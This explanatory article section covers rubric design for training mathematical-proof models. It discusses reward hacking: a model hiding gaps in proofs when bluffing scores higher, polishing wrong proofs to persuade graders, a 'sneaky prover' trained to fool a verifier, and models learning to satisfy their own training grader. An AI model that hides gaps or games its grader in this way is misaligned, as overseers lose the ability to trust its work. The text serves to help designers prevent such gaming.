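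Researchers could test the conjecture by training two copies of a model on the same problems. One copy's marking schemes would reserve most points for the hardest step, while the other's would spread the points evenly over routine steps. Experts would then identify where the gaps were in each proof, without knowing which copy had written it.

### How rubric choices could shape the writing

Penalties for gaps have a stronger effect as the model improves. If seven proofs score 7 and the eighth scores 6 because it omits an obvious check, the eighth gets an advantage of −2.65. The model will learn to include such checks, and possibly every other trivial detail. A reward rubric should therefore state which omissions are acceptable as well as which ones lose points.

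DeepSeekMath-V2's rule for citations is stricter than most. A proof that uses a result from a paper can't score 1 unless it also proves that result. This stops the model from covering a gap with an invented citation. It would also prevent a solver from citing Mihăilescu's theorem in the divisor problem, though the solver could replace it with a few lines of algebra. Research problems often allow no such replacement, so a system that checks citations would be better for them.

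Partial credit for fragments of a proof gives a weak model something to learn from, but the model may learn to write fragments that earn points instead of complete proofs. Points should go to steps that a complete proof would need and that are hard to state without working them out. The designer can also reduce or remove partial credit once the model begins to solve the problems.

A model trained on rubric scores has a reason to hide a gap in its proof if hiding the gap scores higher on average than admitting it. Suppose a proof that admits a missing step scores 2, while a proof that hides one scores 7 if the grader misses the gap and 2 if the grader finds it. If the grader finds 70% of hidden gaps, hiding one earns 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 7 = 3.5 points on average, compared with 2 for admitting it.

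Giving a proof 0 when the grader finds a hidden gap lowers this average to 2.1, still slightly more than an honest admission earns. If the grader also improves enough to find 80% of hidden gaps, bluffing earns only 1.4 points. A designer therefore needs to know how often the grader finds hidden gaps before deciding how many points to give an honest admission.

The credit must also depend on real work. If "I could not finish this proof" earned two points by itself, it would be the best response whenever all other attempts would score 0, and the model would soon learn to give up on hard problems. A safer rubric gives credit for what the proof establishes and for correctly identifying the missing step.

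**Scores for exposition** can have a similar effect. If a rubric adds up to three points for clear writing to the score for correctness, the scores of eight wrong proofs may differ only because of the writing. The model would then learn to make failed proofs more persuasive. Counting exposition only when the proof is correct avoids this, and the clearest of eight correct proofs would still have the highest advantage.

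### Training proofs to be easy to check

In 2024, OpenAI experimented with training models to write readable solutions to school mathematics problems. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues) reports that training a model only to get right answers made its solutions harder for people to check.

Their alternative was a game between models. A small verifier learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. A "helpful" prover earned rewards for correct solutions that the verifier accepted, while a "sneaky" prover earned rewards for incorrect solutions that it accepted. The team repeated the process, training each new verifier on the sneaky prover's latest incorrect solutions.

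As training went on, people with limited time became better at judging the helpful prover's solutions but worse at judging the sneaky prover's. Methods that make correct work easier to check can also make incorrect work more convincing. The helpful prover was also somewhat less accurate than a model trained only for right answers.

Training for DeepSeekMath-V2 also alternates between improving a verifier and improving a proof writer, but none of its models is rewarded for fooling the verifier. Its prompt calls for solutions that are "exceptionally comprehensive and easy-to-follow". Shao and colleagues tested whether the proofs were correct but not whether people could check them faster. The evaluator of QED-Nano's proofs did find them clearer than those of the other small models.

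First Proof judged exposition to be generally weak in October 2026, even though the systems solved more problems than in June. The 2024 method may work less well on research proofs than on school problems, because research proofs are much harder to check.

### Grading the trained model

A score from the training grader can't show whether the model has improved or has just learned to satisfy that grader. In one comparison, DeepSeekMath-V2 beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 problems, but the scores came from DeepSeek's own verifier, and only DeepSeek's model had been trained to satisfy that line of verifiers. The competition results are better evidence because human experts assessed them.

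Using more judgements from the same family of models doesn't solve the problem. One Nemotron proof relied on an invalid symmetry argument, and a counterexample refutes its conclusion. Three versions of Nemotron judged the proof eight times each and gave it full marks all 24 times. An outside jury of three models, one each from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, gave it 0.

Even graders from other companies may make some of the same mistakes as the training grader. At the 2026 IMO, Nemotron's verifier and the outside jury both gave it about 32 points, while the official graders gave it 30. The difference came from two problems on which the official graders gave only one point each. The Nemotron team attributes the difference to a blind spot that the models share. But the models didn't have the official marking schemes, so they may have given partial credit more generously.

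A team should therefore keep a separate set of problems for evaluation, with marking schemes that neither the model nor the people tuning its reward have seen. A model from another company can grade these proofs often and cheaply. It should not be the model that wrote the training schemes (Gemini 3 Pro, in QED-Nano's case), because its grades may favor the same steps and wording as those schemes.

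Human graders should also score a sample of proofs from the start of training and another from the end, without knowing which is which. Suppose the training grader's average rises from 3.0 to 5.0, while the human average on the same proofs rises from 2.8 to 3.6. By the human scores, the model has improved by 0.8 points. The other 1.2 points of the training grader's increase come from the growing difference between the two graders. The proofs with the largest differences are worth reading first, because they show which habits the model has learned from the reward and which rubric items need rewriting before training continues.
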